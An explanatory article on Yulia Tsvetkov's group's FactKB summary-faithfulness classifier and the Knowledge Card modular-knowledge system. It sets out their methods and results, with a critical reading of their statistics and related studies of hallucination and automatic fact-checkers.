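# Yulia Tsvetkov's group on factual reliability and modular knowledge in language models

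## The problem of factual errors and the group's approach

FactKB and Knowledge Card are two systems for making the output of language models more factually reliable. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or following words. The large models behind chatbots write fluently but get some facts wrong. FactKB is a small classifier that judges whether a summary is faithful to the document it summarises. Knowledge Card gives a large model background text written by small models that each specialise in one subject or source, and uses FactKB as one of its filters.

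Both systems come from the research group of Yulia Tsvetkov, an associate professor at the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. She was previously an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the University of Washington's *Yulia Tsvetkov* page. Her group, called TsvetShop, has members at both universities. Shangbin Feng, one of her PhD students at Washington, is first author of both papers. Balachandran, a co-author of both, was then at Carnegie Mellon, where Tsvetkov supervised her doctorate, and is now at Microsoft Research. FactKB appeared in 2023 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Knowledge Card was an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, which the Allen School says placed it in the top 1.2% of accepted papers.

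### How a language model holds facts

A language model stores facts not in a table but in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the text. Much of the factual content seems to sit in the model's feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a memory of keys and values. A pattern in the text so far ("the capital of the USA is") acts as the key, and in response the layer makes certain next words more probable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) bases this account on several earlier studies.

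A language model can store only a finite amount of knowledge in its parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated the limit at 2 bits per parameter, using controlled datasets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which the study estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything retained must be memorised. For scale, storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the year is known to fall within the last five centuries.

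Reasoning can't replace this storage, because nobody can deduce a founding year. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and found that accuracy rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of a model's size (R² = 0.91 over 93 open models). Each tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy by about the same amount. Newer models did not measurably beat older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests.

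### Why the facts go wrong

A hallucination is text from a language model that is false or that its source does not support. Some of it is unavoidable after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that errors would arise even if that text contained none. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then, roughly,

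error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate at sorting.

The exact version of the bound subtracts two correction terms. One is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern to tell them apart, so a model cannot identify the right date if it wasn't in the training data. A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

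A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, and later training could in principle encourage models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

Language models are particularly weak on rare facts, and the explanation for this has shifted since 2023. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shared the then-common view that large models struggle to encode such facts at all. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and had it either continue the text or answer a question at that point. To test recall, they asked four ordinary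 questions about the fact, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but frontier models could not recall 25–33% without first writing out their reasoning. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25.

That result probably overstates how much the models store in general, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text. Li's questions cover more obscure subjects, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. So the 2023 diagnosis still looks right for obscure material, while for encyclopaedic facts the problem is now mostly that models fail to recall what they have stored. Background text in the prompt could plausibly help with both problems, by supplying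 a missing fact or by cueing a stored one.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its parameters stop changing when training ends and retraining a large model is expensive. Feng and colleagues showed this with Codex, an OpenAI model whose training text ended before the 2022 midterm elections in the United States. Codex named the right winner in one of the 88 races in which the incumbent was not re-elected. For governor of Nevada, it named the incumbent, Steve Sisolak, who had lost to Joe Lombardo.

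### Faithful to a source, or true of the world

"Factual" has two meanings in this literature, and each of the two systems addresses a different one. A text is factually consistent if it says only what its source document supports, and true if it matches the world.

A summary can be consistent with its source and still be false. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on rare facts about which documents disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth. The film database IMDb gives August 26, 1910, and a site of poems and quotations gives August 27. A summary of either page is consistent if it repeats that page's date, but at most one of the dates is true. When someone asks a chatbot without supplying a document, the answer has no source to be consistent with, and the person may want to hear about both dates. Even the best of the 32 models tested gave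 both documented answers on only 52.4% of 1,094 questions, and it gave just one on nearly all the rest.

FactKB measures whether a summary is consistent with its source document, and it treats the document as correct even if it contains errors. Knowledge Card is meant to help a model give true answers to questions about the world, so it needs more than a check against a source.

### FRANK: what kinds of errors summaries contain

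The group's work on consistency started before FactKB. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), then all at Carnegie Mellon, set out in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* to replace the single verdict "factual or not" with a list of error types. They took 250 news articles from each of two standard collections: CNN/DM, whose summaries run to about three sentences, and XSum, built from BBC articles, whose single-sentence summaries reword the article heavily. Five existing summarisers for CNN/DM and four for XSum had produced 2,250 summaries of these articles.

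Three crowd workers read each sentence of each summary alongside the article. Each worker marked the sentence as factual or not and, if not, chose the type of error. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers inserted corrupted sentences to catch inattentive workers. On a sample of 201 items, the majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with an expert's (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

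The seven error types fall into three families. The paper's examples all distort one short text, which says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. The text also says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run human trials, and that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready that year.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example of a faulty summary |
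|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Who or what was involved in an event, how they are related, or when and where it happened | The FDA *rejected* the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Discourse | The links between statements, such as their order or what a pronoun refers to | Scientists have to run human trials and *then* sequence the DNA |
| Content verifiability | The article offers nothing to check the statement against, or the grammar makes it meaningless | China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |

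The last example was true by the time the study came out, but it still counts as an error because the article doesn't mention it.

Sixty percent of all the summaries contained at least one error, with rates of 43% on CNN/DM and 92% on XSum. In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) based their case on the XSum half, in which they said over 50% of the errors are semantic frame errors. The appendix of the FRANK paper supports this figure, as the frame types together make up between 52% and 58% of each XSum summariser's errors.

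The majority is thin and depends on how one groups the error types. The largest single type on XSum was information from outside the article, at 34–45%. Annotators often disagreed over whether a wrong relation was a frame error or outside information, and their agreement on error types was only moderate (kappa 0.39). One-sentence summaries also leave almost no room for discourse errors, which raises the share of every other type. On CNN/DM, frame errors were only 37% of the errors made by BART, one of the stronger summarisers on that dataset, and its most common fault was wrong or dangling pronouns.

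Frame errors were worth working on both because of their share of all errors and because the automatic checkers of the time were weak in general. Pagnoni and colleagues compared a range of checkers with the human verdicts and found no correlation above 0.30 over the whole dataset. Measures that count shared words did especially badly on frame errors, since a summary that swaps two names keeps nearly all the right words. Feng, Balachandran and colleagues describe an article about an elephant at Rabat Zoo that threw a stone and hit a girl. The summary was wrong about who the stone hit, and existing checkers didn't detect the error.

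### Knowledge bases, masked words and balanced accuracy

If checkers make errors on entities and relations, one remedy is to train them on a knowledge base, which contains little else. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The best-known public example is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. FactKB mainly uses YAGO, which is derived from Wikidata.

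A model can learn from triples once someone writes them out as text. In masked-word training, the program hides some of the words and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps correctly. The model can use the words on both sides of a gap, which suits it to judging a finished text, whereas a chatbot's model predicts each word only from the words before it. FactKB adds a stage of masked-word training on text from a knowledge base before the model learns to grade summaries.

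Scoring a checker needs some care too. On the XSum summaries in FRANK, a checker that called everything faulty would be right 92% of the time and would be useless. Balanced accuracy avoids this by working out the accuracy separately for the faithful and the faulty summaries and averaging the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries labelled faithful + share of faulty summaries labelled faulty).

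The useless checker scores 0% on the first class and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%, about what random guessing gets. With four classes, guessing gets about 25%.

### Knowledge from many contributors

A better checker can catch a bad summary, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks, such as who won in Nevada. The usual remedy is retrieval augmentation, in which a search system fetches documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works even with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, and the system can be updated by changing the documents.

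In the Knowledge Card paper, Feng and colleagues criticize such systems for usually drawing on one fixed collection, such as Wikipedia, and treating it as complete. They argue that knowledge is modular, an "archipelago" rather than a single "continent". Biomedical papers, mathematical formulae and commonsense facts differ in form as well as subject, and communities differ in what they count as knowledge. A system built from separate modules would let people add, remove or replace one body of knowledge without affecting the others.

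Their second premise is that knowledge is collaborative, so many parties should contribute modules. People who know a field would train a small model on it and upload it to a public model-sharing site, where anyone could plug it into a larger model. Feng has since expanded this idea into a general programme, telling the Allen School that he wants a "modular, compositional, decentralized, and participatory AI future". He argues in a 2025 position paper that a single model underrepresents the diversity of data, skills and people.

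Neither premise by itself requires the modules to be language models. One could just as well divide a document collection by field and invite contributions to each part, and Feng and colleagues concede that retrieval could be extended in this way. They reply that this fits badly with the research community's existing practice of sharing trained models. This argument from convenience leaves open whether a small model is a better way to store knowledge than the documents it learned from.

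## FactKB, a classifier that checks summaries against their sources

FactKB scores a summary against its source document between 0 and 1, where 1 means faithful. The Rabat Zoo summary, a favourable example for FactKB, contains three errors: the stone hits the elephant instead of the girl, the zoo is in western France instead of Morocco, and a tree has also hit the elephant. Feng and colleagues report that FactKB scored the summary 0.004, while three earlier checkers gave it 0.53, 0.93 and 1.00.

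The same appendix has nine more examples. All ten summaries are unfaithful, and FactKB scores each below 0.01. Checking whether it also recognises faithful summaries requires larger tests with both faithful and unfaithful ones.

### From masked facts to a verdict

Feng and colleagues started from RoBERTa-base, an open masked-word model that is tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters. In factuality pretraining, the model fills in blanks in text that a program generates from a version of the YAGO knowledge base cut down to about 15,000 entities. They devised three ways of generating this text and trained a separate model on each.

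Entity wiki gathers the facts that YAGO holds about one entity. If relations r₁ … rₙ link entity e to entities e₁ … eₙ, the text is

e r₁ e₁ ; e r₂ e₂ ; … ; e rₙ eₙ

For Marie Curie, this might give "Marie Curie born in Warsaw; Marie Curie married to ____; Marie Curie field physics". The program randomly hides entities and relations with a probability of 15%, and the model predicts them from the surrounding facts.

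Evidence extraction pairs a single fact with a passage that may contain the answer. The program picks a triple (e, r, e′) at random, hides the second entity and adds the first paragraph of Wikipedia's description of e:

e r ____ + Wikipedia(e)

In the paper's example, the model has to complete "Hillary Clinton party affiliation ____", and the following paragraph describes her as a member of the Democratic Party. This task is the closest of the three to checking a summary, because the model does best by using the paragraph.

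A knowledge walk chains facts together. The program starts at a random entity, steps to one of its neighbours, then to one of that entity's neighbours, and so on for five steps:

e₀ r₁ e₁ r₂ e₂ r₃ e₃ r₄ e₄ r₅ e₅

A shorter example from the paper is "University of Edinburgh located in Scotland located in ____ is a continent", where the answer is Europe. The number of possible walks is roughly the number of entities times the fifth power of the average number of facts per entity. With 15,000 entities and ten facts each, that would be 1.5 billion walks, so the program samples 100,000 of them. It also samples 100,000 facts for evidence extraction. The three bodies of text are small, with 5.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for entity wiki, 12.2 million for evidence extraction and 2.7 million for the walks.

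In the second stage, each model learns to label summaries "factual" or "non-factual" by training on FactCollect. Ribeiro and colleagues assembled this dataset in 2022 from four earlier sets of human judgements, including FRANK. It has 9,567 pairs of a news article and a summary, split nearly equally between the two labels. The model reads the summary followed by the article, and a final layer converts its internal representation of the pair into a probability for each label. Both stages together take about two hours on a cluster of 16 graphics processors.

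FactKB checks a new summary by running one small model once. Several other methods first have to generate and answer questions about the summary, or convert both texts into graphs of their meaning. However, the code that Feng and colleagues released cuts its input at RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The end of a longer article therefore doesn't affect the score, and a faithful sentence about that part could look unsupported.

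### Results on news and on scientific claims

The table compares the three versions of FactKB with the best competing checker on each test. The last column shows plain RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned on FactCollect but had no factuality pretraining. Figures are balanced accuracy in percent, except those for FRANK, which are Pearson correlations with human judgements.

| Test | FactKB, three versions | Best competing checker | Plain RoBERTa |
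|---|---|---|---|
| FactCollect, all | 89.1–89.4 | 87.6 (FactGraph) | 76.1 |
| FactCollect, CNN/DM part | 77.3–78.3 | 76.0 (FactGraph) | 62.5 |
| FactCollect, XSum part | 76.4–77.3 | 71.9 (SummaC) | 62.1 |
| FRANK | .43–.47 | .35 (FactGraph) | .35 |
| CovidFact | 63.7–64.8 | 57.6 (FactGraph, SummaC) | 59.0 |
| HealthVer | 58.5–60.1 | 57.3 (FalseSum+) | 55.0 |
| SciFact | 61.4–63.1 | 61.0 (FactGraph) | 58.1 |

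FactKB leads by less than two points on FactCollect overall. Feng and colleagues call the lead statistically significant, but their significance test compares five training runs of each system, so it accounts for random variation in training but not in the choice of test examples. The test set has only 600 pairs, so a score near 89% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The lead of about five points on XSum is more persuasive, although it was measured on only some of those pairs.

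Combining the two halves of the data also inflates the overall score of every system in the comparison. The 89% is well above the scores on both halves, which can only happen if the halves contain different proportions of faulty summaries. In FRANK, errors were more than twice as common in the XSum summaries as in the CNN/DM ones. With a difference that large, a checker that passed every CNN/DM summary and failed every XSum summary would do well overall but score 50% on each half. The figure of about 77% is a better measure of how well FactKB separates good from bad summaries of the same kind.

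For the FRANK test, Feng and colleagues removed FRANK's examples from the training data. FactKB's correlation of .47 with human judgements is a clear improvement on .35, though it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those judgements. FactKB's advantage was largest on semantic frame errors, the type it was built for, and it was level with its rivals or slightly ahead on the other two families of errors. It did worse than FactGraph in one comparison, rank correlation on XSum, where FactGraph reached .49 and the best version of FactKB reached .39.

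The last three tests come from medicine. CovidFact checks claims from a Reddit forum about COVID-19 against scientific papers and search results. HealthVer checks health claims against coronavirus research. SciFact takes claims from sentences that cite a biomedical paper and compares them with that paper's abstract. None of the models had been trained on such material, and the competing checkers scored between 43% and 61%, which is close to guessing.

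FactKB's best scores of 64.8%, 60.1% and 63.1% are better but still weak. A checker with 65% balanced accuracy has an average error rate of 35% across the two classes. FactKB's lead on SciFact is also smaller than the margin of error, since that test has only 209 claims. HealthVer and SciFact originally had a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, but Feng and colleagues removed those claims to fit FactKB's two labels. Such unsupported statements were the most common error in FRANK's XSum summaries, so these two tests leave out much of what a summary checker has to catch.

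Feng and colleagues acknowledge other limits. FactKB grades the whole summary without locating the error, so its verdict on the elephant summary doesn't show whether the victim, the country or the tree is wrong. Each of the two training stages has its own settings to tune, and too much factuality pretraining makes the result worse. They tested FactKB only on news and scientific text, not on other kinds of writing such as social media posts. FactKB may also inherit biases from RoBERTa and from the knowledge base, and pretraining on a false or misleading knowledge base could leave it unable to detect falsehoods.

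### How much the knowledge base contributes

Comparing FactKB with plain RoBERTa should show what factuality pretraining adds. On FactCollect, RoBERTa scores 76.1% and FactKB scores at least 89.1%. A gain of at least 13 points would be large for an hour and a half of training the model to fill in blanks.

Another experiment in the same paper makes that figure doubtful. Feng and colleagues repeated the method with six language models and six knowledge bases and showed the scores in a coloured grid. In the panel for knowledge walks, the 36 scores run from 83.9% to 89.2%, and RoBERTa with YAGO again scores 89.1%. They present the grid as evidence of improvement over the same models without factuality pretraining, but the panel doesn't give those models' scores. Its colour scale runs from −4 to +4. If the colours show points gained or lost, plain RoBERTa would have scored about 85% in this experiment,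 and the knowledge base would have added about 4 points. This estimate relies on the colour scale, which might stop at 4 even where the gain was larger.

It is also unclear where plain RoBERTa's 76.1% came from. Feng and colleagues write that they ran each method five times, but they give a spread only for FactKB's scores and not for this one, which may come from a different set-up. Their code includes an option to skip factuality pretraining, so anyone could settle the question by training both versions with identical settings.

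The scientific tests offer firmer evidence because plain RoBERTa's scores there include the spread over repeated runs. FactKB's best version beats it by 5.0 to 5.8 points and varies less from run to run. A reasonable estimate is that the extra stage adds about five points on unfamiliar material. The rise from .35 to .47 on FRANK also suggests that the stage helps.

Feng and colleagues' data don't support their description of the three strategies as complementary. A model trained on all three kinds of text scored 89.0% on FactCollect, slightly below each model trained on only one. It also scored lower than those models on the CNN/DM half (76.0%) and the XSum half (74.2%). They report in an appendix that combining the strategies brought no significant improvement.

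The choice of facts used in pretraining seems to matter little. The three versions score within a point or so of each other on most news tests, although one was pretrained on more than four times as much text as another. RoBERTa reached 88.4% on news summaries after pretraining on UMLS, a medical knowledge base, and 87.4% with Atomic, which covers everyday cause and effect. Ten thousand samples worked about as well as 100,000. The most likely explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to attend to names and relations in general, whatever the particular facts. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation directly, but pretraining on triples with scrambled entities could.

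### Whether stored facts could mislead the checker

A faithful summary repeats its source's mistakes, so a classifier that checks consistency should ignore facts from outside the source. FactKB's training only partly encourages this. Evidence extraction rewards reading the passage, but entity wiki rewards memorising facts about the world, since the name of Marie Curie's husband, for example, can't be worked out from her birthplace and field. Fine-tuning then discourages reliance on memorised facts, because annotators counted information from outside the article as an error even when it was true.

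Feng and colleagues did not test which tendency is stronger. A similar checker, described in *AMRFact* (2023), gives some reason for concern. It is a classifier built on the larger version of RoBERTa and trained on summaries that a program had deliberately corrupted. Its developers examined 50 unfaithful summaries that it had labeled faithful. Fourteen of them contained information from outside the article, and in eight of those the information was true. One summary called Martyn Williams a former Wales rugby captain, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. The developers suspect that RoBERTa already encoded this fact. Eight cases is a small sample, and the classifier's output does not show why it accepted them.

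In a controlled test, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to score claims against Wikipedia articles and against versions rewritten to replace a true fact with a false one. When the article was accurate, the model scored an unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the article contained the false fact and the unsupported claim was true, this rose to only about 3%. FactKB has far fewer parameters in which to store facts, but it was deliberately trained on them, so this result doesn't settle whether FactKB relies on stored facts instead of the source. The same rewritten articles would be a good test for FactKB.

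### Later use as a metric

Researchers soon used FactKB to measure other systems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, a paper with Tsvetkov among its authors, wanted language models to rely more on the document in front of them. In their opening example, LLaMA reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answers that it has won two. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, scores each possible next word twice, with the document and without it, and favours words that the document makes more likely:

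adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and they used 0.5 for summaries. FactKB scores rose for all eight models they tested, on both CNN/DM and XSum. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score on CNN/DM rose from 76.8 to 87.8, a relative gain of 14.3%.

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the experiment with eight models and the original FactKB classifier. The FactKB score improved for all eight models on XSum and for six on CNN/DM. Context-aware decoding nearly doubled the time per token, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

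The effect had the same direction in both studies, but the scores differed widely. Both studies tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on XSum with ordinary decoding. Its FactKB score was 29.8 for Shi and colleagues and 54.8 for Xu, who used a different prompt and different sampling settings. FactKB scores are therefore informative only when compared within a single study.

Xu also applied FactKB to summaries of debates and to answers about biomedical papers, but had no human judgements to check its scores against. With ordinary decoding, the average scores were 32.7 on the debates and 89.1 on the biomedical answers. Models may really be that much more faithful in biomedicine, or the scores may reflect the kind of text. FactKB's 60–65% accuracy on scientific claims makes the second explanation plausible.

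### What automatic checkers respond to

Two critiques examined automatic faithfulness scoring more broadly. Neither tested FactKB, but both covered checkers built in similar ways, including some based on RoBERTa.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six checkers. They trained a simple classifier on surface features such as word overlap, then divided summaries into those it judged correctly and those it misjudged. All six checkers did worse on the second group. Ramprasad and Wallace also took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal changes, and compared how much the corrections and harmless rewording changed the checkers' scores. Some checkers' scores changed more after the rewording.

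They also found that empty phrases could raise the scores. The fragment "the document discusses" by itself scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four of the six checkers. Adding it to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors. In one hand-picked case, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. GPT-4o-mini was the least susceptible checker.

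Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five newer checkers on 11 datasets. The best two, GPT-4-turbo and the specialised Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different statements. When one dataset was split into its four parts, making 14 sets in total, there were 5 sets where both checkers flagged fewer than half of the statements that at least one flagged.

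Such disagreements distort comparisons between systems. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 12.9 percentage points when judging single sentences, and one system's by 29.8 points when judging whole summaries. Across eight datasets, it misjudged whether there was a real difference between two systems for 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck did so for 20%. Neither checker ever ranked the significantly worse system first.

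The checkers also relied on word overlap. They caught only about half of the faulty summaries that copied most of their wording from the source, and they tended to reject faithful summaries that paraphrased heavily. If FactKB has the same bias, part of the gain that Shi and colleagues measured for context-aware decoding could come from closer copying, since the method pushes a model towards its source. Their second measure of faithfulness also rose, but it too gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the source, so it would take human ratings to tell whether copying explains part of the gain.

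Godbole and Jia recommend checking any such metric by hand on new material before relying on it. They also had some success adjusting the score at which a checker calls a statement faithful. On one set of answers to web questions, setting this cut-off with labelled examples from one system reduced the average error in the estimated error rates of the other systems from 14.4 points to 3.4. Since FactKB returns a score, its users could do the same.

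Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints*, compared FactKB's scores with human judgements of sentences that describe tables of statistics. The correlation was 0.22. General-purpose measures did worse, at 0.16 and 0.12, but a model trained on human ratings of such descriptions reached 0.59. Tables are well outside FactKB's intended use, so this result is little evidence of how it performs on news summaries, but it shows how poorly the scores can match human judgement when the input changes.

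There appear to be no independent tests of FactKB on summaries by recent language models. FactCollect's examples come from older summarisers, whose mistakes were often cruder. *FaithBench* (2024) tested twelve other detectors on a deliberately difficult set of summaries by newer models, and none got above 58% balanced accuracy. GPT-4-turbo did best, and a checker built on the larger version of RoBERTa scored 55%. FactKB would probably struggle on these summaries too.

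By late 2025 researchers had larger models for checking summaries. *PrefixNLI* (2025) measures the faithfulness of summaries with GPT-4.1 and with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which it calls the state of the art. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as FactKB. FactKB's remaining advantage is that it takes little compute to run on large amounts of text.

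## How Knowledge Card supplies a model with outside knowledge

In Knowledge Card, each small specialised model is a card, and the large model that gives the final answer is the base model. Feng and colleagues designed the system for base models that outsiders can use only by sending prompts and reading the replies, so it adds selected text from the cards to the prompt and does not change the base model's parameters.

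### The cards and the base model

The 25 cards in Knowledge Card all started as copies of OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. Each copy was then trained further on next-word prediction, using a single body of text. The sources include Wikipedia, biomedical papers, legal contracts, maths problems, Reddit posts, film subtitles, Yelp reviews and news about the 2022 midterm elections, although the paper names only 22 of the 25. Some cards were trained on knowledge bases such as YAGO, which a program first converted to text, as in FactKB. Training a card took between 7 hours and 10 days on a cluster with 16 graphics processors.

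The default base model was Codex, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as a card. Feng's copy of the Wikipedia card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *bunsenfeng/knowledge-card-wikipedia*, is a 5.26 GB file, so a single card fits on an ordinary computer. The small size also limits how much a card can store. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about 2.6 billion bits, including whatever remains of OPT's earlier training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the cards hallucinate, drift off topic and sometimes produce garbled text, which is why the system filters their output heavily.

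Since only text passes from the cards to the base model, the cards can differ in design and size. They could range from 125 million parameters, for a contributor with little hardware, to tens of billions, for a well-funded laboratory. The base model can be replaced too, and the cards also improved the results of two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Replacing it has since become a practical need, because Microsoft scheduled text-davinci-003 and the version of Codex used in these experiments to stop responding on its cloud service on June 14, 2024 (*Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*).

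### Bottom-up mode: from 75 documents to three

One of the paper's examples is the question "Who is the senior senator from Tom Brady's birth place?" Answering it requires knowing both that Brady was born in San Mateo, California, and that the state's senior senator at the time was Dianne Feinstein.

In bottom-up mode, every card generates three short documents from the question, for a total of 75. The relevance selector keeps the five closest to the question, the pruning selector shortens them, and the factuality selector keeps three. The program then builds a prompt from a few worked examples, the three documents and the question. In the paper's version of this prompt, one document is about San Mateo's location in California, another is about rumours that Feinstein would retire, and the third is about Brady's return to his hometown.

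Asking each card for more documents made little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that a card writes much the same thing each time, even though it picks its words partly at random. The reason may be their temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is. They list a temperature of 0.1, at which a word that is normally twice as likely as another becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. They don't specify whether this setting applies to the cards or to Codex. If it applies to the cards, near-copies are to be expected, and a higher temperature might make the extra documents more useful.

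The relevance selector uses MPNet, a model that converts a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It then computes the cosine similarity between the vector **d** of each document and the vector **q** of the question:

similarity = (**d** · **q**) / (|**d**| × |**q**|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The program ranks the 75 documents by this number and keeps the top five.

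Knowledge Card scores each document separately, and no rule prevents three near-copies from one card from taking three of the five places. That could hurt performance on a question like the one about Brady, because the document about Feinstein is useful only in combination with one about Brady's birthplace and may look less similar to the question than a second or third document about Brady.

The cards also affect one another because they compete for places. Feng and colleagues added five cards one at a time to ChatGPT and tested how well it sorted news articles into true and false. Balanced accuracy rose from 80.1% with no cards to 85.7% with four (biomedical papers, film reviews, books and news). Adding the Wikipedia card then lowered it to 76.5%, below the score with no cards. Macro F1, which also averages over the two classes, rose from 73.1 to 75.3 at the same step, so the card didn't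 simply make the system worse. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that contributors can add a module without disturbing the rest.

The pruning selector is Pegasus, an existing summarisation model. It shortens each document separately so that several fit into the prompt. This seems worthwhile, since the base model did worse with one document than with several. However, Pegasus doesn't receive the question, so it can cut the detail that the answer depends on. It can also introduce errors, so Knowledge Card uses FactKB to check the summaries.

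### Scoring documents for factuality

The factuality selector gives each document the average of two scores between 0 and 1:

s = ½ × (FactKB score + highest VitaminC score)

FactKB compares the shortened version with the card's original text. A high score means that Pegasus summarised the card faithfully, even if the card's text was false. For the second score, the program searches Wikipedia for related text, and a fact-checking model estimates how well each retrieved text supports the document. The program uses only the highest estimate.

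The fact-checking model comes from Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay's *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and had people write claims that one version supports and the other refutes. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old version refutes the claim that it sold more than 5 million units and the new version supports it. The dataset also includes pairs based on invented edits, for a total of over 400,000 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence. A model trained on it learns to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

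This training makes the model rely on the evidence instead of stored facts. When Schuster and colleagues swapped the evidence for a version that should reverse the verdict, a classifier trained on an older dataset changed its answer in only 56% of cases. Adding their own data to the training raised this to 86%. FactKB had no comparable training.

Knowledge Card uses this model on harder material than it was trained on. The training claims are short, self-contained sentences, but a card's document gets a single score even though it can contain several statements that are not all true. Because Knowledge Card uses only the highest score, a text refuting the document has no effect if another text seems to support it.

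Averaging the two scores also lets a document that fails one check get a middling score. If a card generates a false statement and Pegasus summarises it accurately, FactKB might give 0.98 and the check against Wikipedia 0.06, for an average of 0.52. A true document that Pegasus garbled could get the same average from the opposite pair of scores. Using the lower score would be stricter, because a document would have to pass both checks.

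Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the selector favours subjects that Wikipedia covers well. A true statement about a recent event or an obscure speciality may score low because no article mentions it, and those are the subjects where outside knowledge would help a base model most. The check also relies on a single fixed collection, which they criticise in retrieval systems. To score a document, the program first fetches Wikipedia text that it could have put straight into the prompt.

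To give new knowledge a better chance, they don't always keep the highest-scoring documents. Their method, top-k factuality sampling, discards everything outside the k best scores and then draws at random from the rest. The probability of drawing document i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k best documents.

If four documents have scores of .9, .8, .6 and .2, and k is 3, the exponentials of the top three scores are 2.46, 2.23 and 1.82, which add up to 6.51. The probabilities for the first draw are therefore .38, .34 and .28, and the fourth document cannot be drawn.

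Most of the filtering comes from the cut-off. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best document is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be selected as any other that survives the cut-off. In the example, it is only 1.35 times as likely to be selected as the third, despite a clear difference in score.

With the default settings, though, the cut-off removes at most one document. Only five candidates reach this stage, and k has to be larger than the number of documents kept, which is three. Feng and colleagues don't report k, but it must therefore be 4 or 5. Suppose k is 4, the top four scores are again .9, .8, .6 and .2, and the program never draws the same document twice. The document scoring .2 would still reach the prompt about 58% of the time, compared with 75% if the scores had no influence. The cut-off therefore does little to achieve its stated aim of being strict towards documents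 that are clearly wrong.

It is therefore surprising that the factuality selector mattered most when the researchers removed each selector in turn and repeated the news test. The number of documents may also have changed, which could explain the result. The paper doesn't describe what replaced the selector, and if all five shortened documents went into the prompt, the experiment would not isolate the effect of removing false ones.

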